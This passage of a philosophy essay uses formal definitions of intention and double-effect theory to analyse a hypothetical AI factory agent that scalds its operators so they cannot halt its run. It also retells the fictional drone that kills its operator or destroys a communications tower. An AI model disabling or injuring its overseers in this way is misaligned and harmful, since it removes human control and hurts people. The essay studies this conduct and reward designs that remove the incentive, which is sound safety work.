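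The reason test and the formal definition agree in the table, but they don't always. Suppose that plan A yields 200 instead of 110 and also damages equipment, at a cost of 45, while everything else stays as in Setting 2. Plan A is now worth 155 and plan B 80. Guaranteeing plan A's output raises plan B to 0.8 × 200 = 160, which exceeds plan A's 155. Guaranteeing the loss of oversight alone raises plan B only to 100. The agent therefore did not intend the loss of oversight under the formal definition, even though the loss is worth 40 to the agent and is intended under the reason test. The two disagree because plan B avoids the cost of the damage, so it can match plan A without having all of plan A's benefits. This can't happen with the original outputs of Setting 2, because any damage cost low enough to keep plan A preferable also leaves the loss of oversight intended under the formal definition.

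The table also assumes that the operators are equally likely to halt a run under either plan. In the earlier case where only hot gas in the control room would alarm them, plan B is worth 100 in Setting 2. The choice test then compares 88 with 100, so the loss of oversight counts as intended. Under the formal definition it does not, because guaranteeing plan A's output is enough to raise plan B's value to 110.

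### Whose figures, and which worlds

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the agent's own probabilities to judge what it intended. Suppose the real operators would never halt a run, but the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that they would. The real factory is in Setting 1, but the agent chose as if it were in Setting 2, so it intended the loss of oversight. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, adapt the definition to situations with several agents and assume that every agent knows the same model. They suggest that this more objective view may suit an arbiter or a system designer. An arbiter who used the true probabilities for the factory would clear the agent, even though it acted to prevent an interruption it wrongly thought possible.

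The definition also requires utilities for situations that could never arise. Ashton wonders whether the plane owner should get utility from an insurance payout in a world where there was no explosion. The factory calculation similarly includes a chimney run that somehow produces the control-room route's output. This is not a problem when the agent cares only about how much it produces and whether the run finishes. Utilities would be harder to assign for an agent with more complex preferences, or one that does not reliably maximise anything.

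The amount of calculation also grows with the number of outcomes, since two outcomes give four combinations to check and ten give 1,024. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that the general problem is very hard to compute, but they expect it to be manageable in practice because only a few outcomes usually determine an agent's utility.

### Ward and colleagues' definition

An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the particular result that follows. The surgical robot that lost its patient intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a second step. If an agent intends to affect a variable, it intends the result with the highest expected utility among those it thinks its action might produce for that variable. Under plan A the loss of oversight is certain, so there is only one result to consider, and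 this step changes nothing.

Ward and colleagues object that the second step can select a result the agent has no control over. They imagine an algorithm that recommends videos to maximise viewing time. It gets the most viewing time when a user happens to fall asleep with the app running. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the algorithm intends the user to "watch" only when the user is asleep. That is the wrong way round, since the algorithm can't make anyone fall asleep but does choose videos to keep people watching.

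Ward and colleagues' own definition replaces the action with a policy, written π, and considers outcomes in particular circumstances. A circumstance, e, settles everything that the model leaves to chance. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes of the variables O in circumstance e if three conditions hold:

1. There is a set of variables **Y** that includes O. Each variable Y in **Y** has its own set of circumstances, w^Y, and e belongs to that set for every variable in O.
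2. For some alternative policy π′ in the reference set, E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π′[ΣU, with **Y** as under π in W].
3. Condition 2 fails if we remove anything from **Y** or from any of the sets w^Y.

E_π[ΣU] is the expected total of the agent's utility variables when it follows π. W is the collection of all the sets w^Y. On the right side of condition 2, the agent follows π′, but in the circumstances listed for each variable in **Y**, that variable takes the value it would have had under π. In all other circumstances, it behaves as it normally would under π′.

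Listing circumstances excludes results that would have happened anyway. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, a spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. The spy intentionally causes a submarine to enter the minefield if the submarine follows the signal, but not if the signal never arrives and the submarine wanders in by chance, even though the spy wanted it there.

In setting 2, there is a 0.2 probability that the operators would halt the run if they could and a 0.8 probability that they would leave it alone. To bring plan B up to 110, we need to add plan A's output in both circumstances, but the loss of oversight only where the operators would have halted the run. Adding it in the other circumstance would change nothing, so condition 3 excludes it there.

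The definition therefore implies that the agent intentionally caused the loss of oversight only when the operators would have halted the run. This is awkward if we want to know the agent's purpose. A burglar who cuts an alarm's wire is trying to disable the alarm, even if it was already broken. The factory agent's purpose is likewise the same whether or not the operators would have interfered that day, because it has to choose its plan before it knows whether they would. To judge that choice, it seems enough that the agent intentionally causes the loss of oversight in some circumstance. Ward and colleagues prove that such a circumstance always exists if the agent intends to affect the variable in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's sense, so the two definitions can share a row in the table.

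Ward and colleagues prove that, under this definition, if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model of the world. An agent can't intentionally cause something it believes would happen whatever it did.

### Choosing the reference set

Comparing an action with every alternative can give the wrong verdict, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show with the example of a philanthropist called Daniel. Programme 1 supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, and programme 2 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic supported adds 1 to his utility, and running either programme subtracts 1. Programme 1 is worth 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, programme 2 is worth 2 + 5 − 1 = 6, and doing nothing is worth 0, so he chooses programme 1.

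Suppose the reference set contains both programme 2 and doing nothing. If we guarantee the 5 schools, programme 2 is worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, which is more than 8. If we guarantee the 4 clinics instead, programme 2 is worth 2 + 4 − 1 = 5 and doing nothing is worth 4, both less than 8. The schools are therefore sufficient by themselves, and the definition implies that Daniel intended to support only schools.

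The verdict changes if the reference set contains only doing nothing. Guaranteeing the schools makes doing nothing worth 5, and guaranteeing the clinics makes it worth 4. Guaranteeing both makes it worth 9, which is enough, so Daniel intended to support both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer this verdict, but the other is still a reasonable answer to why he chose programme 1 over programme 2, which would have supported more clinics.

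Ward and colleagues' definition may avoid the difficulty. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the best alternative each time they guarantee a set of outcomes, while Ward and colleagues require only that some alternative policy satisfies the inequality. If we also check minimality against that same policy, Daniel intends to support the clinics as long as doing nothing is among his alternatives.

The factory agent could benefit from the same effect. Suppose that in Setting 2 it also has a plan C, which sends the gas up the chimney and jams a door so that the operators can't reach the controls. Plan C is worth 100, and the agent still prefers plan A. If we add plan C to the reference set, guaranteeing plan A's output is enough by itself, because it makes plan C worth 110. The agent then no longer counts as having intended the loss of oversight under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, because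 it has gained a second way to disable its overseers.

Suppose a man chooses between two jobs that each pay $1,000, and takes the one that impresses his girlfriend over the one that pleases his parents. If we compare his choice with not working, he intended both to earn the money and to impress her. If we compare it with the other job, he intended only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way. Plan C is like the other job, because the agent would have had the loss of oversight under that plan too.

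As with the blocked chimney, leaving plan B out of the reference set can clear the agent, even in Setting 3. Abandoning the run is worth 0, and plan A would still be worth 72 without the loss of oversight, so the choice test counts that loss as unintended. The formal definition gives the same verdict, because guaranteeing a finished run with an output of 90 makes abandoning the run as good as plan A, and guaranteeing the loss of oversight adds nothing. The reason test still counts the loss as intended, because plan A would be worth 18 less without it.

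Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including the default action in the reference set. This is often doing nothing, and sometimes what society would regard as the moral choice. In their example, someone can save George, or save both Tom and Jim but ruin a new pair of shoes, and chooses George. If we compare this only with doing nothing, we conclude only that the rescuer intended to save George. If we also include saving Tom and Jim, we conclude that the rescuer intended to keep the shoes clean as well. Similarly, the factory's reference set should include the chimney, because that option would have hurt nobody. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that people may disagree about the right set, which is a reason to settle it before working out the verdict.

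### Instrumental control incentives

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define a related idea that needs no reference set. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable X if it matters to the agent how its decision affects X, apart from the decision's other effects. Formally, the following must hold for every optimal policy π* and some decision d:

E_π*[U_{X_d}] ≠ E_π*[U]

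The right side is the agent's expected utility under its optimal policy. On the left, the agent still follows that policy, but X takes the value it would have had if the agent had made decision d.

In the factory, let X be the loss of oversight and d be plan B. The optimal policy is plan A, so the left side is the value of plan A when the operators can still halt the run, which we have already worked out. In Setting 2 the left side is 88 and the right side is 110. In Setting 3 they are 72 and 90, so the agent has the incentive in both settings. In Setting 1 both sides are 110, so the agent doesn't have the incentive.

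We use the same figures here as for the reason test, but an instrumental control incentive requires only that the two sides differ, in either direction. If operators with oversight usually rescued failing runs, losing them would make plan A worse. The agent would still have an instrumental control incentive over the loss of oversight, but no reason to want it.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal diagram allows such an incentive over X if and only if a directed path runs from the agent's decision through X to the agent's utility. Ward and colleagues require the same path for intention, and their proof relies on minimality. If the decision doesn't influence a variable, the variable takes the same value under either policy, so guaranteeing that value changes nothing. If the variable doesn't influence the agent's utility, guaranteeing its value doesn't change that utility. In either case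 we can drop the variable from the set, so it can't belong to a minimal one.

They also prove that for any diagram with such a path, there are some equations and probabilities under which the agent intentionally causes the outcome, though it may not do so under the actual ones. All three settings can share one diagram, in which the decision affects oversight and oversight affects whether the run finishes. In Setting 1 the probability of a halt is zero, so oversight has no effect on whether the run finishes, even though the diagram includes that path. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams can't show the relative strength of incentives, so we also need the figures to distinguish a benefit that only contributes to the decision from one that changes it.

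A designer can use this result to remove an intention by cutting the path. Everitt and colleagues discuss a system that recommends posts and could earn more clicks by manipulating its users' opinions. They propose rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the users' original preferences, so that it would gain nothing by changing anyone's opinions. If the model used preferences that the system had already influenced, manipulation could again increase its reward.

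We could similarly reward the factory agent for the output that each plan would be expected to produce if the operators could halt the run. The loss of oversight would then no longer affect the agent's reward, so the agent could not intend that loss under Ward and colleagues' definition. In Setting 3, plan A would be worth 72 and plan B 80, so the agent would use the chimney. In Setting 2, plan A would be worth 88 and plan B 80, so it would still send the gas through the control room.

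## Whether the injury can be separated from the loss of oversight

The calculations so far concern only the loss of oversight. Someone defending the agent could accept every verdict in the table and still deny that it intended to hurt anybody. The defence has three premises:

1. To finish the run, the agent needed only that the operators could not halt it.
2. Being unable to halt the run is not the same as having an injury. A jammed door would have served just as well.
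3. An agent intends, as a means, only what its goal requires.

It follows that the agent intended the loss of oversight and merely foresaw the injury. But something very close to a harm, such as silence instead of injury, would nearly always have served an agent equally well. So if this defence works for the factory agent, it works for almost anyone who harms people as a means, and double effect forbids hardly anything. Philosophers call this the closeness problem.

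The problem goes back to Foot's 1967 paper, which is also the source of the cave example Pruss uses for his possibility test. Foot imagines the trapped party explaining that they didn't want to kill the man blocking the exit, "only to blow him into small pieces". She thought this ridiculous, but she thought defenders of double effect would have trouble saying where to draw the line. Bennett raised the same problem for the terror bomber, who needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends. If they came back to life afterwards, his plan would still have worked.

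McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, calls the idea in premise 3 the "narrow conception" of an intended means and finds it plausible in some cases. If someone's only defence against a murderous attacker is a flame-thrower at close range, followers of Aquinas hold that the defender can intend only to incapacitate the attacker, while knowing that the flames will kill him. But if the defender can say this, it is hard to see why the bomber can't say that he intended only to make people look dead. The factory agent's excuse is better than the bomber's, since there are many harmless ways to stop somebody pressing a button.

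### Four versions of plan A

In Setting 3, the agent picks plan A only because nobody will be able to halt the run. We can vary the injury and the loss of oversight separately and work out what plan A would be worth in each combination. The chimney is worth 80 in all of them.

| Value of plan A | Operators can't halt the run | Operators can halt the run |
|---|---|---|
| Operators injured | 90 | 72 |
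| Operators unhurt | 90 | 72 |

The two rows are identical, so the choice between Plan A and the chimney depends only on whether the operators lose their oversight, not on whether anyone gets hurt. Plan A ranks above the chimney if they lose it and below if they keep it.

Now suppose that the agent counts the injury as a cost of 5.

| Value of plan A, with injury as a cost | Operators can't halt the run | Operators can halt the run |
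|---|---|---|
| Operators injured | 85 | 67 |
| Operators unhurt | 90 | 72 |

This agent still picks plan A, which it values at 85, over the chimney, which it values at 80. If it could send the gas the same way and lock the operators out without hurting them, it would prefer that option, which it values at 90. It therefore has a reason to avoid the injury but causes it anyway. It would switch from plan A to the chimney only if it subtracted more than 10 for the injury.

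These figures don't show which combinations the agent thought it could bring about, so they don't establish the defence's claim that the injury was a side effect. In the factory we described, the operators can't halt the run because they are hurt. Plan A therefore leaves them hurt and unable to halt the run (top left of the table), or unhurt and able to halt it if they happen to be wearing heatproof suits (bottom right). The remaining case of unhurt operators who still can't halt the run (bottom left) would require a jammed door or a cut cable, and plan A includes neither.

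We can imagine plan A without the injury in two ways. If we move straight down the left-hand column, removing only the injury, the plan is worth 90 and the agent keeps to it. If we move diagonally, removing the injury and whatever it causes, the plan is worth 72 and the agent switches to the chimney. Bennett's remedy for the two bombers requires the diagonal move. The injury then counts as intended under both the choice test and the reason test, even if the agent dislikes it, as the surgeon is sorry about the leg.

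Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story with a similar structure at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. He described a drone that killed its operator in a simulated test because the operator kept trying to override its mission, according to a news report in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* (2023). In the next part of the story, which Gizmodo quoted, the drone would lose points for killing the operator, so it destroys the communication tower the operator uses to call it off.

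No such simulation took place. The society explained that Hamilton had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* (2023) reproduces the society's update, in which Hamilton says, "We've never run that experiment". The story is a good test of our concepts, but it is therefore not evidence about how drones behave.

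The lost points correspond to a penalty on the injury, raised until attacking the operator is no longer worthwhile, and the attack on the tower corresponds to the lock-out. When the drone changes targets, we learn that it didn't want the operator's death for its own sake. It had still intended the death, because before the penalty, killing the operator was how it stopped the orders. Similarly, a burglar who finds the window barred and picks the lock instead had still intended to break the window. William FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, makes the general point that if an agent would lose interest in a death once it had some other way to reach its goal, the death was not its end but may still have been its means.

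### The same problem in causal models

The choice of variables in a causal model can reverse the verdict, even though the model explicitly lists what causes what. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's Loop Case.

In the ordinary trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. The person at the lever would pull it even if the side track were empty. In the Loop Case, the side track curves back and rejoins the main track before it reaches the five. The trolley would still hit them if the man's body did not stop it. People typically find pulling the lever less acceptable in this version.

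Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's first model has separate variables for whether the trolley hits the man (TH), whether he dies (D), and whether the trolley stops before it reaches the five (TS). The equations are D = TH and TS = TH, so the collision causes both the death and the stopping. If each death is worth −1, pulling the lever is worth −1 and leaving it alone is worth −5. If we guarantee the collision, leaving the lever alone is also worth −1, so there is no motive to pull it. If we guarantee only the man's death, six people die unless the lever is pulled, so the motive remains. By their definition, the person at the lever intended to hit the man but not to kill him.

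Their other model leaves out the collision. It has only the death and the stopping, with the equation TS = D. If we now guarantee the death, the trolley stops and leaving the lever alone is as good as pulling it, so the person at the lever intended to kill the man. Nothing about the tracks, the man or the person's preferences has changed. (Kamm, who separates acting because an effect will occur from acting in order to produce it, would question even the intention to hit him.)

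We can do the same with the factory. In the first version, which we have assumed so far, the burns disable the operators. In the second, the burns are too slight to stop anyone from pressing a button, but the gas also melts the control panel. In both versions the agent foresees burned operators who can't halt the run. To apply the guarantee test in Setting 3, we check what would bring plan B up to plan A's 90.

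| What we guarantee under plan B | Value if the burns disable the operators | Value if the gas burns them and separately melts the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 80 |
| The injury | 100 | 80 |
| The loss of oversight | 100 | 100 |

If the burns disable the operators, guaranteeing the injury also removes their oversight and makes the chimney the better plan, so the agent intended the injury. If the gas disables oversight by melting the panel instead, guaranteeing the injury leaves oversight in place and the chimney remains the worse plan, so the agent intended only the loss of oversight. Subtracting 5 for the injury changes neither conclusion. Plan A is then worth 85, while the chimney with the injury guaranteed is worth 95 if the burns disable the operators and 75 if they don't.

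The gas could also burn the operators too badly to press anything and melt the panel. The agent would then have two sufficient means, much as the man with the wallet had two sufficient reasons. Guaranteeing the burns would be enough to make the chimney better, so the formal definition counts the injury as intended. The choice and reason tests don't, because without the burns the panel would still have melted and plan A would still be worth 90.

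So far, the verdict has depended on how the agent believes the factory works, which we can ask about. If it expects that operators in heatproof suits would halt the run, it believes the burns are what disable them. If it expects the suits to make no difference, it is relying on something else to disable them.

It is harder to rule out a change to the model that splits the injury, the way Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner split the death from the collision. Suppose one variable records whether the heat reaches the operators' hands, and this causes both their inability to press the button and their pain and scarring. The chimney is worth 100 if we guarantee the heat on their hands, but 80 if we guarantee only the pain and scarring. The agent then counts as having intended to scald the operators' hands but not to hurt them, which is the same problem as in the case of the party in the cave.

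Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the model without the collision suits a person who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. The right variables would then be the ones the agent itself distinguishes. This rule is sensible for explaining the agent's choice, but it has the odd consequence that two agents could get different verdicts for the same act. An agent that lumped scalding and suffering together would have intended the suffering, while one that knew more about human anatomy could separate them and be judged less harshly.

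Separating the injury from the loss of oversight matters less if the injury itself helps the agent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner mention a trolley case in which the man on the side track is planning to blow up ten other people, and the definition then implies an intention to kill him. Similarly, if the operators' injuries would put them in hospital and keep them from reporting the agent, the injuries would still be useful to it even if the model used a finer set of variables.

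### How close is too close?

FitzPatrick's first reply to Bennett is that the bomber has mistaken one of his means for a side effect. The bomber has no bombs that merely stun people and can't rely on miracles, so he expects to make the civilians look dead by killing them. FitzPatrick makes the same argument about someone who shoots a fleeing mugger in the back with a shotgun and says afterwards that the aim was only to stop the mugger and recover a wallet. The shooter did aim to stop the mugger, and meant to do it by killing or gravely injuring him.

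The operators are in the same position as the mugger. The agent aimed to stop them from halting the run, and it expected to do this by injuring them. This is an objection to premise 3, because agents intend the means they adopt, even when they could have reached the goal by other means.

Lawrence Masek builds this reply into his definition of intention. According to Simon Fitzpatrick's *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis* (2014), Masek holds that an agent intends an effect if the effect is its end, or if it believes that the effect belongs to the causal sequence leading to its end. The injury belongs to that sequence if the burns disable the operators, but lies on a separate branch if the gas melts the panel instead. Fitzpatrick notes, however, that Masek leaves "causal sequence" rather vague, so the injury could still be split into smaller pieces.

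William FitzPatrick accepts that the bomber could say he intended the bombs to strike the civilians hard enough to make them look dead, and that their deaths were a further effect. The same argument for the factory agent would be that it intended only for the heat to reach the operators' hands. We can't answer this argument by pointing to the causal sequence, because the pain and scarring are no longer part of it.

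Several criteria of closeness are meant to block this move. One appeals to the identity of acts, but it would turn almost every foreseen harm into an intended one. The argument for it is that blowing the man up and killing him are a single act under two descriptions, so it would be bizarre to intend one and not the other. However, diverting the trolley and killing the man on the side track are also a single act. So are sending the gas through the control room and injuring the operators, even in Setting 1, where their injury did not help the agent.

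Certainty is no better as a criterion, since the person at the lever may be sure that the man on the side track will die and still not aim at his death. Logical entailment is too strict. As FitzPatrick points out, crushing a skull doesn't logically entail a serious injury, yet nobody could claim to have aimed at the crushing but not the injury.

FitzPatrick's own criterion compares states of affairs instead of acts. The trolley's change of track causes the man's death, whereas the man's being blown to bits is what his death consists in. FitzPatrick calls the second relation constitutive. An agent that knows of such a relation cannot aim at one side of it without aiming at the other, just as an archer cannot aim at a spot on a target without aiming at the target. He limits the criterion to relations that hold by nature, so a teacher can give a student a failing grade without intending the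 loss of financial aid that the university's rules attach to it.

In the finer model of the factory, having one's hands scalded is part of being injured, so an agent that intended the scalding intended the injury. It need not have intended everything that followed. In one of FitzPatrick's examples, someone cuts an attacker with a knife to get away, and the attacker bleeds to death a day later. The death is a separate event, so the person with the knife may have intended only the cut. Similarly, if an operator died of an infected burn a week after the run, the factory agent could have intended the burn but not the death.

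In some cases between instant death and death a week later, nobody can say whether the injury and the death are one event or two. FitzPatrick admits this and offers no strict definition of "constitutive". He compares these cases to dusk, which doesn't stop us from telling day from night.

FitzPatrick's treatment of area bombing raises a more serious difficulty for the factory case. He holds that a bomber who flattens a whole district to kill one militant can't call the residents' deaths a side effect, because destroying an area partly consists in destroying whoever is in it. Filling an occupied control room with scalding gas looks rather similar. If it is, the agent intended the injury even in Setting 1, where it only wanted to get rid of the gas. Yet FitzPatrick also says that someone who pulls away a plank doesn't thereby intend the fall of the person standing on it. It isn't clear which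 of these two cases the control room resembles more.

FitzPatrick has another way to tell the cases apart. He thinks seeking out harm to people and using it is typically worse than acting despite it. The area bomber and the factory agent in Setting 1 act despite the harm they cause, while the agent in Setting 3 uses what happens to the operators. But that difference concerns what the injury was for, which is what the counterfactual tests were meant to detect.

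The philosopher Alison Hills, quoted by Simon Fitzpatrick, also objects to closeness criteria in general, because an agent can intend one thing without intending another, however close the two are. A bomber can intend to destroy the ball-bearing factory without intending to destroy the largest factory in the city, even though they are the same building. The objection is strong if "intends" has the functional sense we have been using. The agent's expectation that the operators will feel pain may play no part in explaining why it chose plan A, however tightly the pain is tied to the heat. A closeness criterion may still be a good rule for deciding what an agent is answerable for, but it doesn't describe what led the agent to act.

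### Involving people in something harmful

In a 1989 article, Warren Quinn tried to make this question unnecessary by proposing that double effect should concern how an agent involves people in its plans, whether or not it intends to harm them. In what he calls harmful direct agency, an agent deliberately involves people in something to further its purpose "precisely by way of their being so involved", and they are harmed as a result. He considers all other harmful agency indirect and easier to justify. The terror bomber needs his bombs to strike the civilians, and the bombs kill them, so his agency is direct whether he needs them to die or only to appear dead.

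Quinn adds that the agent must be violating some right that the victims have independently of the principle. Otherwise the principle would count against a commander who orders soldiers into battle in a justified war, knowing that some will die.

If the burns disable the operators, the agent's agency is direct. The agent exposes them to hot gas because the exposure will stop them from halting the run, the exposure injures them, and they have a right not to be treated that way. In Setting 1, their exposure does not help the agent, so its agency is indirect. Its agency is also indirect if the gas melts the panel, because the agent then needs the operators to lose their controls, and losing their controls does not burn them.

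Simon Fitzpatrick restates Quinn's idea as a counterfactual test of whether the agent's goal required the victims' involvement. The test has to be applied carefully when the victims are in the agent's way, which is where the 2017 attempt to automate double effect went wrong. We have to imagine the operators still at their desks but unaffected by the gas.

He also argues that Quinn's version fits the results of trolley experiments better than the versions based on closeness or on Masek's definition. This supports Quinn's version as a description of how people judge agents, but it does not settle what the agents intend.

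Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, argue that Quinn doesn't escape the closeness problem. In their main example, Jack wants to ask Mary out in the library but would feel awkward with Sam there, so he sends Sam away with a false story about music at a coffeehouse. He knows that drunk drivers racing along the route will hit Sam, and Sam dies. This is direct agency, because Jack deliberately involved Sam in something that served Jack's purpose and led to Sam's death. Yet the death was no more useful to Jack than the civilians' deaths are to the tactical bomber.

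The factory agent could do something similar by sounding a false alarm to get the operators out of the control room, knowing that the corridor outside is full of hot gas. It needs them to leave, but their burns do not help its plan. Under Quinn's principle, this belongs in the same category as burning the operators to silence them.

Quinn could reply that the harm must come from the very aspect of the victims' involvement that served the agent. This would excuse Jack, because Sam's absence from the library served Jack, but the road killed Sam. But it would also excuse the terror bomber, who needed the civilians only to look dead. To excuse Jack and still condemn the bomber, Quinn would have to say how closely the useful aspect must be connected to the harm.

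Fischer and colleagues also argue that an accident can change Quinn's verdict. Suppose we want to save valuable books from a bomb in a library, and we send Mary to carry the bomb away without telling her what it is. It kills her, and our agency is direct. In another version, we give her a steel case and ask her to put the books in it, foreseeing that the bomb will probably kill her. She forgets her instructions, carries off the bomb instead, and dies. What we intended for her never happened, so it can't have contributed to her death. Our agency was therefore indirect, and Mary's mistake seems to have made our conduct easier to justify.

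FitzPatrick adds a case in which the principle is too lenient. A bomber plans to destroy an empty city, which the enemy government, watching from a distance, believes is still occupied. He then learns that the people have returned, and he bombs the city anyway. He doesn't need them there, so his agency is indirect under the principle, though the raid looks very much like terror bombing. Similarly, if the agent planned to melt the panel while the operators were at lunch, and went ahead when they came back early, their burns would be indirect harm under Quinn's principle.

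McMahan thinks Quinn's approach is broadly right but should not rely on rights. He imagines someone who sends a wealthy uncle out into a storm to close the car windows, hoping to inherit if lightning strikes him. The chance of a strike is one in a million, but lightning kills the uncle. Sending him out just to close the windows would have violated no right, and on Quinn's account the person's actual intention can't make it a violation. Under Quinn's principle, then, nothing is especially wrong with sending him out.

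In McMahan's revision, there is a stronger presumption against an act if the agent intends to affect someone or involve them in its plans, and strictly intends an effect on them that meets one of these conditions:

- It is itself bad for them.
- The agent believes that it is bad for them under some other description.
- The agent believes that it is enough, in the circumstances, to cause them significant harm or a high probability of it.

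McMahan holds that intending such an effect is morally equivalent to intending the harm, because the agent knows it can't produce one without the other.

If the burns disable the operators, the agent intends hot gas to reach them and believes that this will injure them, so plan A meets the last condition. Splitting the injury into smaller effects doesn't help the agent, because the heat on their hands would be enough to cause the pain and scarring. McMahan takes the terror bomber to intend that his bombs land on people, and the agent likewise intends the gas to reach the operators. This counts against a defender who says the agent strictly intended only that the operators be unable to halt the run, which burns nobody. The false alarm also meets the last condition, so anyone who objected to Quinn's verdict on Jack will object to this result as well.

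The revision condemns too much unless it has exceptions. For example, summoning someone for jury duty restricts their liberty and serves a purpose through them, but it is not wrong. McMahan therefore allows for "nullifiers", which cancel the usual significance of the intention, such as the victim's consent, guilt, or duty to do what the agent intends. The attacker's guilt explains why the defender may use the flame-thrower. None of these nullifiers applies to the operators, who did nothing wrong, did not consent, and had no duty to be exposed to the gas.

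Quinn and McMahan show how an act could be specially objectionable even if the agent didn't intend the injury, but they don't show that the agent did intend it. Their arguments may be enough to decide whether plan A was wrong, but we can't use them to predict whether the agent would injure people again if it had a harmless way to lock out its overseers.

### What the plan accomplishes

In *Plans and their Accomplishment*, Pruss (2006) also gives up the claim that the harm must be intended, but he looks at what the agent's plan does in the world. He imagines a rich eccentric who will give billions to famine relief if someone breaks into his zoo at night and kills the first mammal they see. The first mammal the killer sees is the zookeeper, and the killer knows this but doesn't care. Since the fact that the zookeeper is human doesn't help explain the shot, Pruss concludes that the killer intended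 to kill a mammal but not, strictly speaking, a human being.

He then changes the principle to cover the case. An act is intrinsically wrong because of something bad in itself, such as a death, if the agent accomplishes that bad thing. An agent accomplishes whatever actually fulfils its plan, however we describe it. A mammal's death fulfilled the killer's plan, and that death was the zookeeper's, so the killer accomplished it. Similarly, if a chief executive tells a subordinate to do whatever it takes to win a contract, and the subordinate wins it by bombing a competitor's offices, the executive has accomplished a bombing, even if she never expected one.

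This suits an AI agent whose plan contains only a general step, such as making sure nobody halts the run. If burning the operators fulfils that step, the agent has accomplished the burning, even if the plan doesn't mention burns. If the melted panel fulfils it, the burns are a further effect, as in Setting 1, where the plan has no such step.

The difficulty is that an effect is always distinct from its cause, as Pruss insists when he defends tactical bombing. The bomber accomplishes the explosions that cause the civilians' deaths, but not the deaths themselves. Someone who throws a bystander in front of a trolley to stop it could say much the same, because the plan requires only that the bystander's body absorb the trolley's energy, which is distinct from the death it causes.

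Pruss therefore adds that it is typically wrong to accomplish a grave danger to an innocent person who has not consented. Absorbing a trolley's energy is a grave danger in itself, while a trolley's taking a different track is dangerous only if somebody is on that track. The principle would cover the operators if the plan relied on scalding gas reaching them, because the agent would have accomplished a grave danger to them even if their injuries counted as a further effect.

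Pruss leaves open how to tell one accomplishment from another. His main principle applies to the agent directly if the heat reaching the operators' hands and the burning of their hands are a single accomplishment, but only the extra principle applies if they are two. He says accomplishments can't be divided as finely as our descriptions of them, because otherwise double effect would justify almost everything. This rules out the most extreme way of splitting the injury but doesn't show where the splitting has to stop.

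### Doing without a criterion

Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, a chapter of a book defending double effect, argues that philosophers have exaggerated the problem and that the principle needs no criterion of closeness. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?*, however, distinguishes several versions of the objection and argues that the strongest may be an unsolved dilemma built from two of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also finds no clear resolution.

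Without a criterion, we have to judge the factory agent by what it believed and how it expected its plan to work. If it expected the operators to lose control of the run because they were hurt, their injury was one of its means, even though a jammed door would also have worked. If it expected them to lose control because the panel would melt, the injury was a side effect.

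## When the loss of oversight tips the choice of plan

In Setting 3, plan A yields 90 and the chimney yields 100. The agent picks plan A only because burned operators can't halt the run. Under the choice, reason and guarantee tests, the loss of oversight is therefore intended, and so is the injury if the burns are what disable the operators.

The argument behind these verdicts has three steps:

1. The agent would have used the chimney if it had expected the operators to stay able to halt the run.
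2. It therefore chose plan A because plan A would disable them.
3. An agent that chooses a plan because the plan will have a certain effect chooses it in order to produce that effect.

Kamm could accept steps 1 and 2, but she rejects step 3. Her objection also threatens the functional definition we have been using, under which an agent intends an effect if expecting that effect helps explain its choice.

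### Acting because an effect will occur

Kamm gives the example of someone who decides to go on living because life will not be painful, and who would decide otherwise if it were going to be. It doesn't follow that this person goes on living in order to be free of pain, because freedom from pain is a condition of the decision and not its aim.

Liao (2008) sets out Kamm's Party Case in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* before criticising it. We want to give a party in order to have fun. The party will leave a big mess, and we wouldn't give it if we had to clean up alone, but we expect our friends to feel indebted to us and so to help. Kamm treats this feeling as a minor harm to them. We give the party because they will feel indebted, since otherwise we would call it off, but we don't give it in order to make them feel that way.

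Kamm explains this by distinguishing primary from secondary reasons. Fun is the primary reason for the party, and it would be enough if parties made no mess. The mess is an objection to the party, and the friends' indebtedness removes that objection. The indebtedness is a secondary reason because it keeps the primary reason strong enough to act on, but producing it is not the host's goal. Liao imagines a different host, who does have that goal. This host is running for the board of a country club and gives a party so that the guests will feel indebted and vote for the host.

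Kamm's Munitions Grief Case is closer to the factory case. Bombing a military facility will also kill civilians, and only the community's grief over their deaths will stop it from quickly rebuilding the facility. Bombing would be pointless if the community were going to rebuild quickly, so the attackers would call off the raid if they learned that no civilians would die. By the choice test and the reason test, they intend the deaths. Kamm disagrees. In her view, the bombs have already produced the military success, and the deaths may be a side effect that helps to sustain it.

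Kamm made this distinction earlier, in *Failures of Just War Theory*. She contrasts grief that prevents a bombed munitions plant from being rebuilt with a case from Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which a pilot's bombs hit both a munitions factory and a children's hospital, and the enemy sues for peace because of the children's deaths. Kamm thinks it matters morally that the deaths produce the peace in Thomson's case, whereas the grief only preserves the damage the bombs did to the plant.

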